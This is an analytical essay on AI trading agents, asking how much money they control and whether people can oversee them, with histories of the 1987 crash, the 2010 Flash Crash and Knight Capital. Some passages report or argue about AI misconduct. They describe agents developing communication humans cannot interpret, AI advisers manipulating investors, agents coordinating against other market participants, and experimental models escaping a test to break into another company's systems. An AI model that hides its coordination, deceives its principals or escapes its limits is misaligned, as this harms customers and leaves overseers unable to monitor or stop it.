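Having a person approve every trade is usually impractical. The 3,505 accounts in the first of Barton and colleagues' trading systems together made about 42,000 decisions an hour. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take about 350 people working without a break. An automatic detector that wrongly flagged 1% of decisions would raise about 420 false alarms an hour. Breeden has said that relying on human approval for every action is unlikely to be realistic, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

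Agents could also leave people less time to respond. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned that widespread use of agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent worked as intended. A bank that now has a day to find cash during a bank run might then have an hour.

For now, people seem to make most decisions. In the 2026 UK survey, 80% of the firms that answered the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Of these firms, 46% let agents act within set limits, 22% reported agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The survey received 105 full responses, and the results describe only the firms that took part.

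Agents may also get around the limits people set. Hall warns that agents learning alongside one another may start to communicate in ways that people generally can't interpret, which would make the resulting risks hard to monitor and control. A firm that meant to keep its agents apart might then not notice them working together.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, proposes giving agents revocable access to financial tools. Regulators would prepare powers in advance to cut agents off in high-risk situations. These powers are useful only if someone recognises the danger early enough, which depends partly on prediction. Using them also becomes more disruptive as more of the economy comes to rely on the agents.

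### Control lost over years

People could also lose control gradually, without a crash. Hall says money moves to the traders who earn the most, so people leave any part of the market where programs outperform them. Early in his career, he raced other traders to react to new economic data. He thinks no sensible person would now expect to make money that way.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems manage 5% of all invested money and earn 8% a year, while people manage the rest and earn 5%, and everyone reinvests their returns. AI systems would manage more than half of the money after about 105 years. If owners also move 5% of the money managed by people to AI systems each year, this would take only 11 years. Most of this faster shift happens because owners want a better return, without any AI system taking money by force.

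Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals we can measure, and that these goals will gradually crowd out what we actually want. Profit, for instance, is easier to measure than whether a company makes people's lives better. In one of his examples, investors try to use their profits to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

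Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes a similar outcome that does not require a single dominant system. Companies automate their management because automated companies make deals faster. They increasingly trade with one another, and over time they produce less of what people need while using up resources people depend on. A company that slowed down would lose business to the others, so no company can stop the process alone.

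Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy has mostly served people until now partly because it depended on them as workers and customers. An investor today loses money if a factory can't find workers or nobody buys its products. If automated companies could grow by selling mainly to one another, an investor could earn a good return without serving many people. Governments that collected most of their taxes from such companies would also depend less on their citizens, which would make it harder for citizens to change course by voting.

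*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) argues that competition can favour agents with harmful traits, and that a group of agents can behave in ways that testing each one separately would not reveal. A fund that checked its agents only one at a time might therefore approve a group that together moved money in ways its customers did not want.

This slow version has the highest stakes and the least evidence. The four works contain scenarios and arguments, but no measurements of such a drift in real investment. The most doubtful step in the argument is from higher returns to the neglect of human interests. Investors have pursued returns for centuries, while laws, customers and workers have limited the harm. For people to lose control, AI would have to weaken those limits as well as earn more money. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think it could, but that would require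 far more automation than markets have now.

### Prices that work without anyone understanding them

Perhaps the best reply is that nobody has ever understood the market as a whole. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that prices make such understanding unnecessary. When tin becomes scarcer, its users don't need to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. The higher price leads them to use less, and thousands of people who know almost nothing about one another adjust in the right direction.

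This reply shows that we can do without a good deal of prediction and explanation, and that requiring a person to understand every price movement would be a mistake. An opaque program that trades on good information may even make prices more useful to people who could never follow its reasoning.

Hayek's reply works only if prices reflect what many different people know and want. If a thousand agents use the same model, misread the same headline and sell, the lower price reflects their shared mistake and very little local knowledge. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, programs that learned to trade less aggressively also made prices less informative. The reply is therefore weakest when agents share a model or learn to coordinate, which are the cases that worry critics most.

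It also does little to help people assign responsibility or intervene. Hall mentions that the Bank of England bought UK government bonds in autumn 2022 because funds linked to pensions had to sell them quickly. The Bank could not choose what to buy from the falling price alone. It first had to know which funds were selling and why.

### Better records and the power to withdraw

Another reply is that software leaves better records than people do. A firm can store every prompt, order and model version, then rerun the agent with one headline removed, which it cannot do with a human trader. An investigator who suspects that an agent's written reasons are false can change the supposed cause and see whether the trade changes. This makes it easier to explain trades and assign responsibility for them, and is probably an improvement over relying on people's memories.

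Good records of one agent aren't enough to rerun the whole market, because the other traders' records belong to other firms. Chance also complicates a rerun. Wang found that different random seeds produced different returns. Records help people intervene only if someone checks them while the agent is trading. According to Legal 500, more firms in the 2026 UK survey had controls on data risks before deployment than had ongoing monitoring afterwards.

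The last reply is that owners can withdraw their money even if they don't understand the system managing it. This addresses people's ability to intervene, and it is most convincing against the slow version. In the example above, AI systems managed more than half of the money after 11 years because owners kept moving it to them, and owners could also move it back.

But the power to withdraw mainly protects owners from agents that serve them badly, and it gives everyone else much less protection. Owners usually withdraw because of poor returns. A program that coordinates with its rivals earns more, so its owner has less reason to withdraw, even though other people pay for the profit. An owner who withdraws because of the harm gives up income while competitors keep theirs. Hurried withdrawals can also cause a crash, since agents may have to sell what they hold to return the money.

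## How much money AI agents already control

Agents that sell together, or that coordinate, can do little harm to a large market unless they control a lot of money. The often-cited statistic that algorithms do 60% to 70% or more of US share trading is weak evidence that machines already run the market. The number is old, its source is unclear, and it mostly counts programs that carry out decisions made by people or by fixed rules.

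### What the 70% figure counts

WatersTechnology's *High-Frequency Trading Special Report*, written while Mary Schapiro chaired the SEC (2009 to 2012), puts high-frequency trading at up to 70% of US stock volume, citing only "certain estimates". Later sources often apply similar numbers to automated trading in general. For example, Dom Alberto's *algorithmic and high frequency trading* attributes a share of 60% to 73% to FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. That attribution deserves little trust, because the same web page cites an SEC report from April 2026 but calls Gary Gensler the SEC's chairman, though he had left more than a year earlier.

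Estimates also vary because people count differently. High-frequency trading has no precise legal definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014). Every trade also has a buyer and a seller, so if programs are on only one side of 70% of trades, they do 35% of the buying and selling. Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency firms' share in large stocks was about 42%, not counting the big banks.

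We would learn little about AI even from an accurate figure. Suppose a pension fund's manager decides to sell 100,000 shares. A program splits the order into 500 small ones, and a market maker's program buys them all. Algorithms handled both sides of every trade, but a person decided to sell. Reg Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading* quotes SEC staff as calling algorithms "pervasive in today's markets". Markets already accept orders from software, so an AI agent needs no new infrastructure to trade.

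### Surveys of autonomy

Surveys of financial firms cover AI directly, but their percentages measure different things. The UK figures below come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and its 2026 successor, which DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) summarises. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查：30%機構已採用 95%料加快應用* reports the Hong Kong survey, and CIO Dive reports the survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group.

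| Survey | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 | Uses of AI | 2% made decisions fully autonomously |
| UK, 2026 | Firms that answered in full | 2% had agents with broad autonomy |
| Hong Kong, July–August 2026 | Financial institutions | 30% used agents, and another 25% were testing them |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial firms | 62% had agents, and 93% of those gave them autonomy |

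The two UK results don't show that autonomy stayed at 2%. The 2024 survey counted AI uses of every kind, from fraud checks to trading. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of uses involved some automated decisions, though many of those systems still needed people for critical or ambiguous cases. In 2026, the 2% was about two of the 105 firms that answered in full.

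DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of the UK firms surveyed, or about nine, used agents to execute trades or planned to within a year. That may understate use among firms that trade, because the respondents included insurers and others that may have little reason to use a trading agent. The survey also counts a small firm and a global bank equally, so two firms with broadly autonomous agents might manage a few million pounds or hundreds of billions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), ten respondents accounted for 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, so a handful of firms may matter more than all the rest.

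The Cloud Security Alliance's numbers imply that about 58% of financial firms have agents with some autonomy, nearly thirty times the UK figure for broad autonomy. Much of the gap probably comes from how autonomy is defined, since a looser definition could also count the 46% of UK firms that let agents act within set limits. None of these figures measures trading. Hong Kong's institutions used agents for finding data, drafting, writing software and some trading-related work, with varying human involvement.

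### What banks and hedge funds disclose

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report of 13 November. A week later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expect to stay in work for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but there are also technical reasons to expect slow progress.

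The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* reported in 2025, after talks with firms that trade their own money and with systematic hedge funds, that where these firms used neural networks, they mostly ran them as rules-based systems with a person involved. The firms were also experimenting with strategies that could run almost alone. According to the report, an autonomous trader needs far more data than a model with the single, clear task of predicting a price, because it must also learn when to trade, how much to risk and how to respond to other traders. Many markets have too little data for this.

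Other accounts suggest that firms are delegating more work to AI agents. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large US banks giving agents jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management. Paperjam (2025) quotes two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, who wrote that "some institutional investors" were starting to use systems that invest without human oversight, though the quote doesn't specify how many.

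These accounts may not contradict one another, because firms can mean different things when they say that a person decides. A manager might approve a model each morning and let it choose 10,000 trades by evening. The firm could truthfully say that people control its trading, though nobody approved any particular trade. If the model had learned its own policy, it would be an AI trading agent whatever the firm called it.

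Adoption could also slow for a time if more capable models make banks more cautious. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the limits of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several US banks then cut their own agents off from critical systems, restricted how long they could run and kept passwords out of their reach, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of Reuters reporting. One of Reuters' sources said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models.

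### Agents at retail brokers

When Robinhood launched agentic trading for ordinary customers in May 2026, the agent could trade only shares, using money the customer had put into a separate account, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. Robinhood notified customers of each trade.

*Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (finanzen.at, 2026) reports that by early October, more than 150,000 customers had opened these accounts and their agents were using Robinhood's tools nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account a day, but an agent can use a tool only to look up a price, so this doesn't show how much they traded.

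The average customer's assets give a rough estimate of how much money these agents control. Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports 28.7 million funded customers and $396 billion in assets at the end of September, or about $13,800 per customer. If every agent's account held that much, agents would control about $2.1 billion, or 0.5% of the assets at Robinhood. The real sum could be much smaller, since many customers may have deposited only a little money to try the feature. It could also be larger if wealthy, active traders signed up first.

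By comparison, the funds most likely to use the strategies that failed in August 2007 had more than $160 billion, and they borrowed to multiply the amount they could invest. The estimate for Robinhood would have to be too low by a very large factor for its agents to control as much money.

Larger institutions are keeping outside agents away from customers' accounts. Charles Schwab, a US broker with $13.3 trillion in client assets, told analysts in October that it was blocking unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). It plans a controlled connection that would let an outside model look up a balance but not move money. JPMorgan also restricts outside agents, as do Citigroup and Bank of America, according to The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

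Schwab alone holds about 34 times as much as Robinhood, so most retail money is probably still out of reach of such agents. That could change fairly quickly, because the firms mainly cite security and liability, and a safe way to connect would address much of that concern. Banks also profit from cash that customers leave in low-interest accounts, and an agent could move it somewhere better. That motive for keeping agents out may last longer.

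Counting agents also misses people who trade on an AI's advice. Four in five less-experienced UK investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help with investing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Some will have asked what a bond is, but others may have bought what the model suggested, and they could make similar trades even if no agent had access to their accounts.

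### Bot wallets in crypto and prediction markets

Individuals can more easily trade with their own software in cryptocurrency markets and in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying*, a Bloomberg opinion column on Advisor Perspectives, a river scientist who had never traded describes building a system with the help of an AI coding tool. The system connects to three exchanges, uses a language model to estimate probabilities and trades around the clock without supervision. Surveys of regulated firms would not include people like him.

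The column also says that 14 of the 20 most profitable accounts on the prediction market Polymarket are "reportedly" bots, and that AI agents run more than 30% of Polymarket wallets (accounts that hold cryptocurrency). It credits the second figure to the analytics platform LayerHub, "based on CoinDesk's data". The column does not explain how anyone identified the bots, so both claims should count as unverified.

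The second claim would be hard to establish even with complete trading records. A wallet that trades every few seconds, day and night, is almost certainly run by a program. But the trades don't show whether the program used a language model to choose them or followed a simple rule, such as buying whenever the same bet is cheaper on one site than on another. Even software written by an AI coding tool may follow a fixed rule once it runs.

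The share of wallets that agents run can also differ from the share of money they control. Suppose 300 of 1,000 wallets belong to agents and hold $50 each, while the other 700 belong to people and hold $500 each. Agents then run 30% of the wallets but control about 4% of the money. If agents' wallets instead hold more than people's, as the claim about the most profitable accounts would suggest, the share of wallets would understate how much money agents control.

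Barton and colleagues' study of 3,505 customer-funded accounts is better evidence, because the laboratory built the system and knew that a language model chose each trade. It shows that agents already trade cryptocurrency with customers' money, but not how common this is elsewhere.

### A few weeks of live trading

Live contests have drawn attention to agents' profits, though the agents trade tiny sums. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 began in October 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help. After about two and a half weeks, two had made money and four had lost it. The best had gained about a fifth, and the worst had lost more than half.

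Chance alone could easily produce a winner like that. Suppose six traders have no skill, and each one's returns have a standard deviation of 100% a year, which is plausible for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Over three weeks, the standard deviation is 100% × √(3/52), or about 24%. If their results are independent, the best of the six will be ahead by about 30% on average. A gain of about 20% is therefore no evidence of skill. The heavy losses are slightly more informative, because they show the models took large risks.

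Skill takes a long time to show even in calmer markets. Suppose an agent is skilled enough to beat the market by an average of 10% a year, which is excellent, with a standard deviation of 20% a year around that average. Over three weeks, its expected lead is only 0.6%, while luck typically moves the result by 4.8%, so it will trail the market in about 45% of three-week contests. A contest would have to run for 16 years before the expected lead was twice the typical effect of luck, and the model would be long out of date by then.

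### What backtests leave out

Because live trading records are short, much research on trading agents uses backtests, which apply a strategy to past data. Xia and colleagues examined reporting practices in 80 studies of systems that chose trades and then took the resulting gains or losses, mostly on past data or in simulation.

| Practice | Studies reporting it, out of 80 | What can go wrong without it |
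|---|---|---|
| Keeping earlier and later data separate | 50 | The strategy learns from events that had not yet happened |
| Including companies that later failed | 48 | The test covers only survivors |
| Subtracting trading costs | 47 | Frequent trading looks too profitable |
| Stating how orders execute | 47 | The strategy gets prices that no trader could have got |

Some studies may have followed these practices without reporting them, but omitting them can make a losing strategy look profitable. For example, a strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every day and gains 0.10% a day before trading costs seems to earn more than 28% a year. If each purchase and each sale costs 0.06%, the strategy loses 0.02% a day.

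Leaving out failed companies can distort measured returns as much. Suppose an agent invests equally in ten stocks, of which nine rise by 5% and one becomes worthless. The agent loses 5.5%, but a researcher who downloads price histories only for companies that still exist will calculate a gain of 5%.

Language models make it harder to test trading strategies on past data. Even if a researcher gives the model only information from before each trade, its training data already cover what happened next. In Wang's test, a model recalled share movements from 2022 without being given any data, which shows how strong this effect can be. A clean test has to start after the model's training data end, which leaves only a short period for a recent model.

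Researchers can also fool themselves by testing many versions of a strategy. If they backtest 100 strategies that have no skill over one year, and each strategy's annual returns have a standard deviation of 20%, the best will show a gain of about 50%. In a 2025 report, the Bank of England also warns that a model can fit its training data so closely that it does well in a backtest but badly in live trading.

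Market impact is the most important omission from ordinary backtests when judging the danger of agents acting together. A backtest assumes that prices would have followed their historical path whatever the agent did, which is almost true for one small account. But if a good backtest leads 10,000 customers to adopt the same strategy, they will buy at higher prices and sell at lower ones than it showed, because it assumed that nobody else would send the same orders. Customers can't detect the harm their agents would do together by backtesting each agent separately, however carefully they do it.

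### Money that nobody has counted

No one appears to have published a figure for how much money AI systems trade without human approval. Firms report whether they use agents, brokers report the number of accounts, and analysts of prediction markets count wallets. Even a broker that added up the money in the accounts that AI agents trade would not know how many customers read a proposed trade before approving it.

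The total would also be of limited use, because the danger depends on how much the agents have borrowed and how thin the market is. In one hour, 1,544 of the accounts in Barton and colleagues' study bought the same token. If each had spent $500, a figure chosen only for illustration, together they would have spent about $770,000. An order of that size would barely affect the price of the largest US shares but could greatly move the price of a thinly traded token.

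## What past crashes show about algorithms under stress

Even the deepest markets sometimes have few buyers for a few minutes, and a sale they would normally absorb can then make prices fall sharply. Algorithms can start such a fall by sending too large an order, amplify it by selling because prices have dropped, or withdraw from the market and leave other sellers without buyers. No single firm can correct a general withdrawal the way it can correct its own faulty order.

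### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage drop. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as the market falls.

Suppose a fund has $100 and never wants to have less than $90. Its rule is to hold shares worth five times whatever it has above $90, so it starts with $50 in shares and $50 in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund has $95 and may hold only $25 in shares, so it must sell $20 of its remaining $45 in shares. The rule protects one fund well, but it works only if somebody else buys the shares.

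In practice, the insurers mostly sold index futures, which are contracts that set a price now for a basket of shares at a later date. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady found that the insurers sold about $4 billion of futures on 19 October. Other traders knew that the insurers would have to keep selling, and some sold before they did.

Portfolio insurance amplified the October 1987 crash but probably didn't start it, since prices had already dropped sharply the week before. Its role is also disputed because markets fell just as far in countries where few funds used it. Computers calculated how much portfolio insurers should sell, but people still placed most of the orders. The morning after the crash, the Federal Reserve promised to supply banks with cash and companies began to buy back their own shares, which helped prices recover.

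### Thirteen minutes on 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. The main official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces its summary.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. Worries about Greek debt had depressed prices all day. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

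At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. The company wanted to protect shares it already owned. It set the program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price and no minimum time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

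A volume target makes sense if high volume means that many investors want to buy. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, and the program sells 9% of that number, or 900, in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 20,000 a minute, the program sells 1,800, even though no new investor has arrived.

High-frequency traders probably bought many of the first contracts and built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The futures price fell about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

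In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders then traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the market's volume, but increased their total holding by only about 200. They were mostly selling to one another, which the two regulators called a "hot potato" effect. The orders waiting to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's amount, and the price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

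At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. By about 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

About 400 points of the Dow's 1,000-point loss came before the sudden plunge. Slides by the SEC (2010) show that the index was already down 3.9% at 2:40 and down 9.2% at its low a few minutes later.

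The selling program kept running after the market turned. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,600 a minute, and sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, or more than 7,000 a minute. Once buyers had returned, prices rose fast even though the program was selling almost three times as quickly, so the sale can't explain the crash on its own.

### Shares for a penny

Many individual shares fell furthest after the futures had begun to recover. At about 2:45, automated systems at many firms that supply liquidity paused because prices had moved beyond preset limits. The pauses were meant to give people at the firms time to think. They didn't know whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the exchanges would later cancel some of their trades, or whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about.

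Some firms came back with wider spreads or smaller quotes, and many left the market completely. Others traded by hand and could follow only a few shares. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where these orders competed for the few remaining bids. Some were customers' standing instructions to sell if a share fell to a certain price.

When no real bids remained, orders traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers posted only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Other shares traded at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges cancelled them all that evening. But over 98% of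 the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

Each firm's decision to pause was reasonable, and regulators might well have criticised a firm that kept trading on prices it didn't trust. The damage came from many firms pausing at once. No one had planned for this, because each firm had tested its safeguard assuming the others would keep trading.

### Fast traders who behaved as usual

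*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records that show which account was on each side of every E-mini trade. It sorts more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. It classifies as high-frequency traders 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day without holding much on the three days before the crash. About 190 slower accounts with the same habits on those days are classified as market makers. The paper classifies the other accounts separately for each day, including the day of the crash, and counts those that ended a day with a large net purchase or sale as long-term buyers or sellers for that day.

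Their numbers suggest why the price fell so far:

| Quantity on 6 May | E-mini contracts |
|---|---|
| Planned sale by the mutual fund company | 75,000 |
| Excess of long-term selling over long-term buying, 2:32 to 2:45 | about 30,000 |
| Most that high-frequency traders held together | about 4,000 |
| Most that market makers held together | 1,500 |

The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts during the four days, which equaled a fifth of the excess selling. Most of the rest was bought by traders who may have been selling shares at the same time, and such traders wanted a lower price in return for buying.

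Kirilenko and colleagues also checked, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. The market makers normally bought as prices fell, but this pattern changed during the crash. The high-frequency traders normally bought just before prices rose and sold just before they fell, and the study found no significant change in this pattern while prices were falling. On the days before the crash, they made 34% of all immediate purchases at the best ask, but 58% of the last hundred contracts' worth before the ask went up.

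This doesn't clear the firms of blame. A trader who never holds much and sells quickly when prices drop is harmless in a market with other buyers, but the crash shows that the same behavior can do harm once those buyers have gone. Firms can therefore help cause a crash by trading as they do every day, so tests on ordinary days may give no warning. The data also omit orders that never traded, so the study can't show who cancelled their bids.

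The wording of the conclusion has softened over the years. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) wrote that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, revised 2014) says these traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The final version stresses that their pattern of trading did not change. Aldridge (2026) still summarises the paper as finding that they amplified the crash. These statements are compatible, but each on its own could give a reader quite a different idea of who was at fault.

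### A broken link between markets

Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen think the official account leaves out a step. Their paper *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers "suggestive evidence" that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the large seller with only the buyers in one market.

Arbitrage normally connects sellers of E-mini futures with buyers of shares. If the futures become slightly too cheap, an arbitrageur buys them and sells SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 and trades like a single share. As the regulators observed, this spreads the fall, but it also makes the fall smaller in any one market. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices stopped matching across markets just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash.

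At the worst point, traders could have bought E-minis for over 1% less than buyers were offering for SPY, which is nearly the same thing. Arbitrageurs normally take such a profit within a fraction of a second, so something must have kept them from trading. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the mutual fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, which would make the seller that many people blame for the crash one of its main victims.

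The regulators' account and this one can both be true if arbitrageurs first spread the selling to shares and then stopped. The regulators suspected that, near the bottom, arbitrageurs were unable or unwilling to buy enough. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives one possible reason they stopped. Reports of SPY trades began to reach the market late at about the time the crash started, and the delay grew to 90 seconds. At that point, the reporting system began to label the trades as delayed, and prices recovered almost immediately.

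If traders noticed their data were wrong, they had good reason to leave the market, and to return once they knew which prices were old. But heavy trading might have caused the delays, in which case the delays were only a symptom. Aldrich and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The evidence also makes the role of the five-second halt less certain, because the halt and the relabelling happened so close together. Either could have brought the buyers back, or the halt might have made the relabelling possible.

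Message data can at least rule out the simple explanation that messages overwhelmed the market's computers during the Flash Crash of May 2010. On 9 August 2011, when traders were also very nervous, the CME handled more messages than on any previous day, and the E-mini did not crash.

### The spoofing case

Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded futures from London, with 22 criminal counts, according to doc.surf's *2010 flash crash*. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see supply or demand that isn't real. They said he had kept large sell orders in the E-mini's order book, slightly above the market price, in the hours before the crash. Terrence Hendershott, one of the three economists behind the study of automatic quotes in New York, gave evidence for the CFTC that imbalances between buy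 and sell orders affect prices.

Aldrich and colleagues tested this using the whole order book, millisecond by millisecond. They found many more sell orders than usual in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the best ones. On the days they examined, imbalances that deep in the book had little or no relation to later price changes. They concluded that Sarao very probably didn't cause the crash, and that even if he did, he couldn't have foreseen it. They couldn't rule out that some firm's program was monitoring that part of the book and withdrew from the market in response to the orders there.

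Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, and a judge later sentenced him to a year of home confinement. The plea did not establish that he had caused the crash. If one man's unfilled orders could have briefly removed a trillion dollars from the value of shares, the market was fragile enough that something else would probably have done so before long.

According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash and their main report almost five months after. Menkveld and Yueshen's paper came out nine years later, and Yueshen still wrote that nobody understood the true cause. Regulators had the legal power to demand the records, and most of the important trades took place on one exchange. But outside researchers never saw the trading programs' code, and nobody can rerun the day without the large sale,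 without Sarao or without the late data.

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had installed new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software used the same signal that had once switched that function on. When customers' orders arrived, the old function kept sending more orders to the market because it no longer detected when those orders were complete.

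According to the SEC's later order against Knight, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers send unwanted orders as well.

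This was a malfunction at one firm, and other firms' algorithms mostly just took the other side of its trades, so it provides almost no evidence about whether many working systems can cause a crash together. It belongs with the evidence on human control, because the people in charge had the warnings and the power to stop the program but didn't know what to stop for 45 minutes.

### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

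After 15 October 2014, the Flash Crash no longer looked like a freak event. Between 9:33 and 9:45 that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 16 basis points and then rebounded. Bond prices rise when yields fall, so this was a flash rally. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news explained the swing during those twelve minutes.

A joint report that took five US authorities nine months found no single cause. Fast trading firms, which people expect to withdraw under stress, seem to have been more reliable than banks in this case. They offered smaller quantities but kept their spreads narrow and accounted for most of the trading, while banks widened their spreads and some briefly stopped quoting. Prices moved in small steps without gaps, and the market reversed without a trading halt.

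On 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Central bankers who investigated for the Bank for International Settlements again found several contributing factors rather than a single cause. The fall came at the quietest time of the day, when the traders on duty in Asia had less experience with the currency and lower risk limits. Dealers who had sold customers protection against a fall in the pound had to sell more pounds as it fell, much as portfolio insurers had sold shares in 1987.

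This time a halt may have made things worse. The CME paused trading in sterling futures, but most currency trading happens elsewhere, and it continued. Some firms used the futures price to set their own quotes, so they stopped quoting when it disappeared. The 2010 pause was in the market where most of the important selling was happening, which may be why it seems to have worked better.

### Isolated falls and general ones

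A few famous crashes can't show how high-frequency traders usually behave under stress. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, studied many sudden price moves in US shares. On average, high-frequency traders supplied liquidity during these moves by taking the other side of slower traders' orders, and there was little evidence that they caused the moves.

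High-frequency traders supplied more liquidity than they took when a single stock made an extreme move, but they took more than they supplied when several stocks did so at once. Limits on how much unwanted stock a firm can hold could explain the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm trades 100 stocks and can hold at most $5 million of unwanted shares. If one stock plunges, the firm can buy $1 million of it and sell a little of the index to protect itself. If all 100 plunge, buying $1 million of each would leave the firm with a $100 million bet on the whole market, which would be hard to hedge because everyone else wants to sell the index too.

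People often quote only the reassuring half of this research. *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, a summary of an earlier version based on NASDAQ data from 2008 and 2009, reports that the fast firms help stabilise markets during unstable periods. The other half matters more for the worry about AI agents, because agents that share a model would be most dangerous when they sell many assets together.

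The reassuring half of the evidence is also open to dispute. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) looked at 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that in extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, fast traders made the fall significantly worse, while slower traders helped prices recover. The findings may depend largely on the length of time studied. A firm that sells heavily for one second and buys for the next nine has supplied liquidity over the ten seconds as a whole, but its selling still hurt others who were trying to sell in the first second.

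### A fear gauge and a false headline

On 5 August 2024, Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4%, its worst day since 1987, and it regained most of the loss the next day. Interest rates had just gone up in Japan, and investors who had borrowed cheaply in yen to buy other assets were selling them to repay their loans. Quantitative funds went through the same kind of sell-off in August 2007, also because they had borrowed money and held similar positions.

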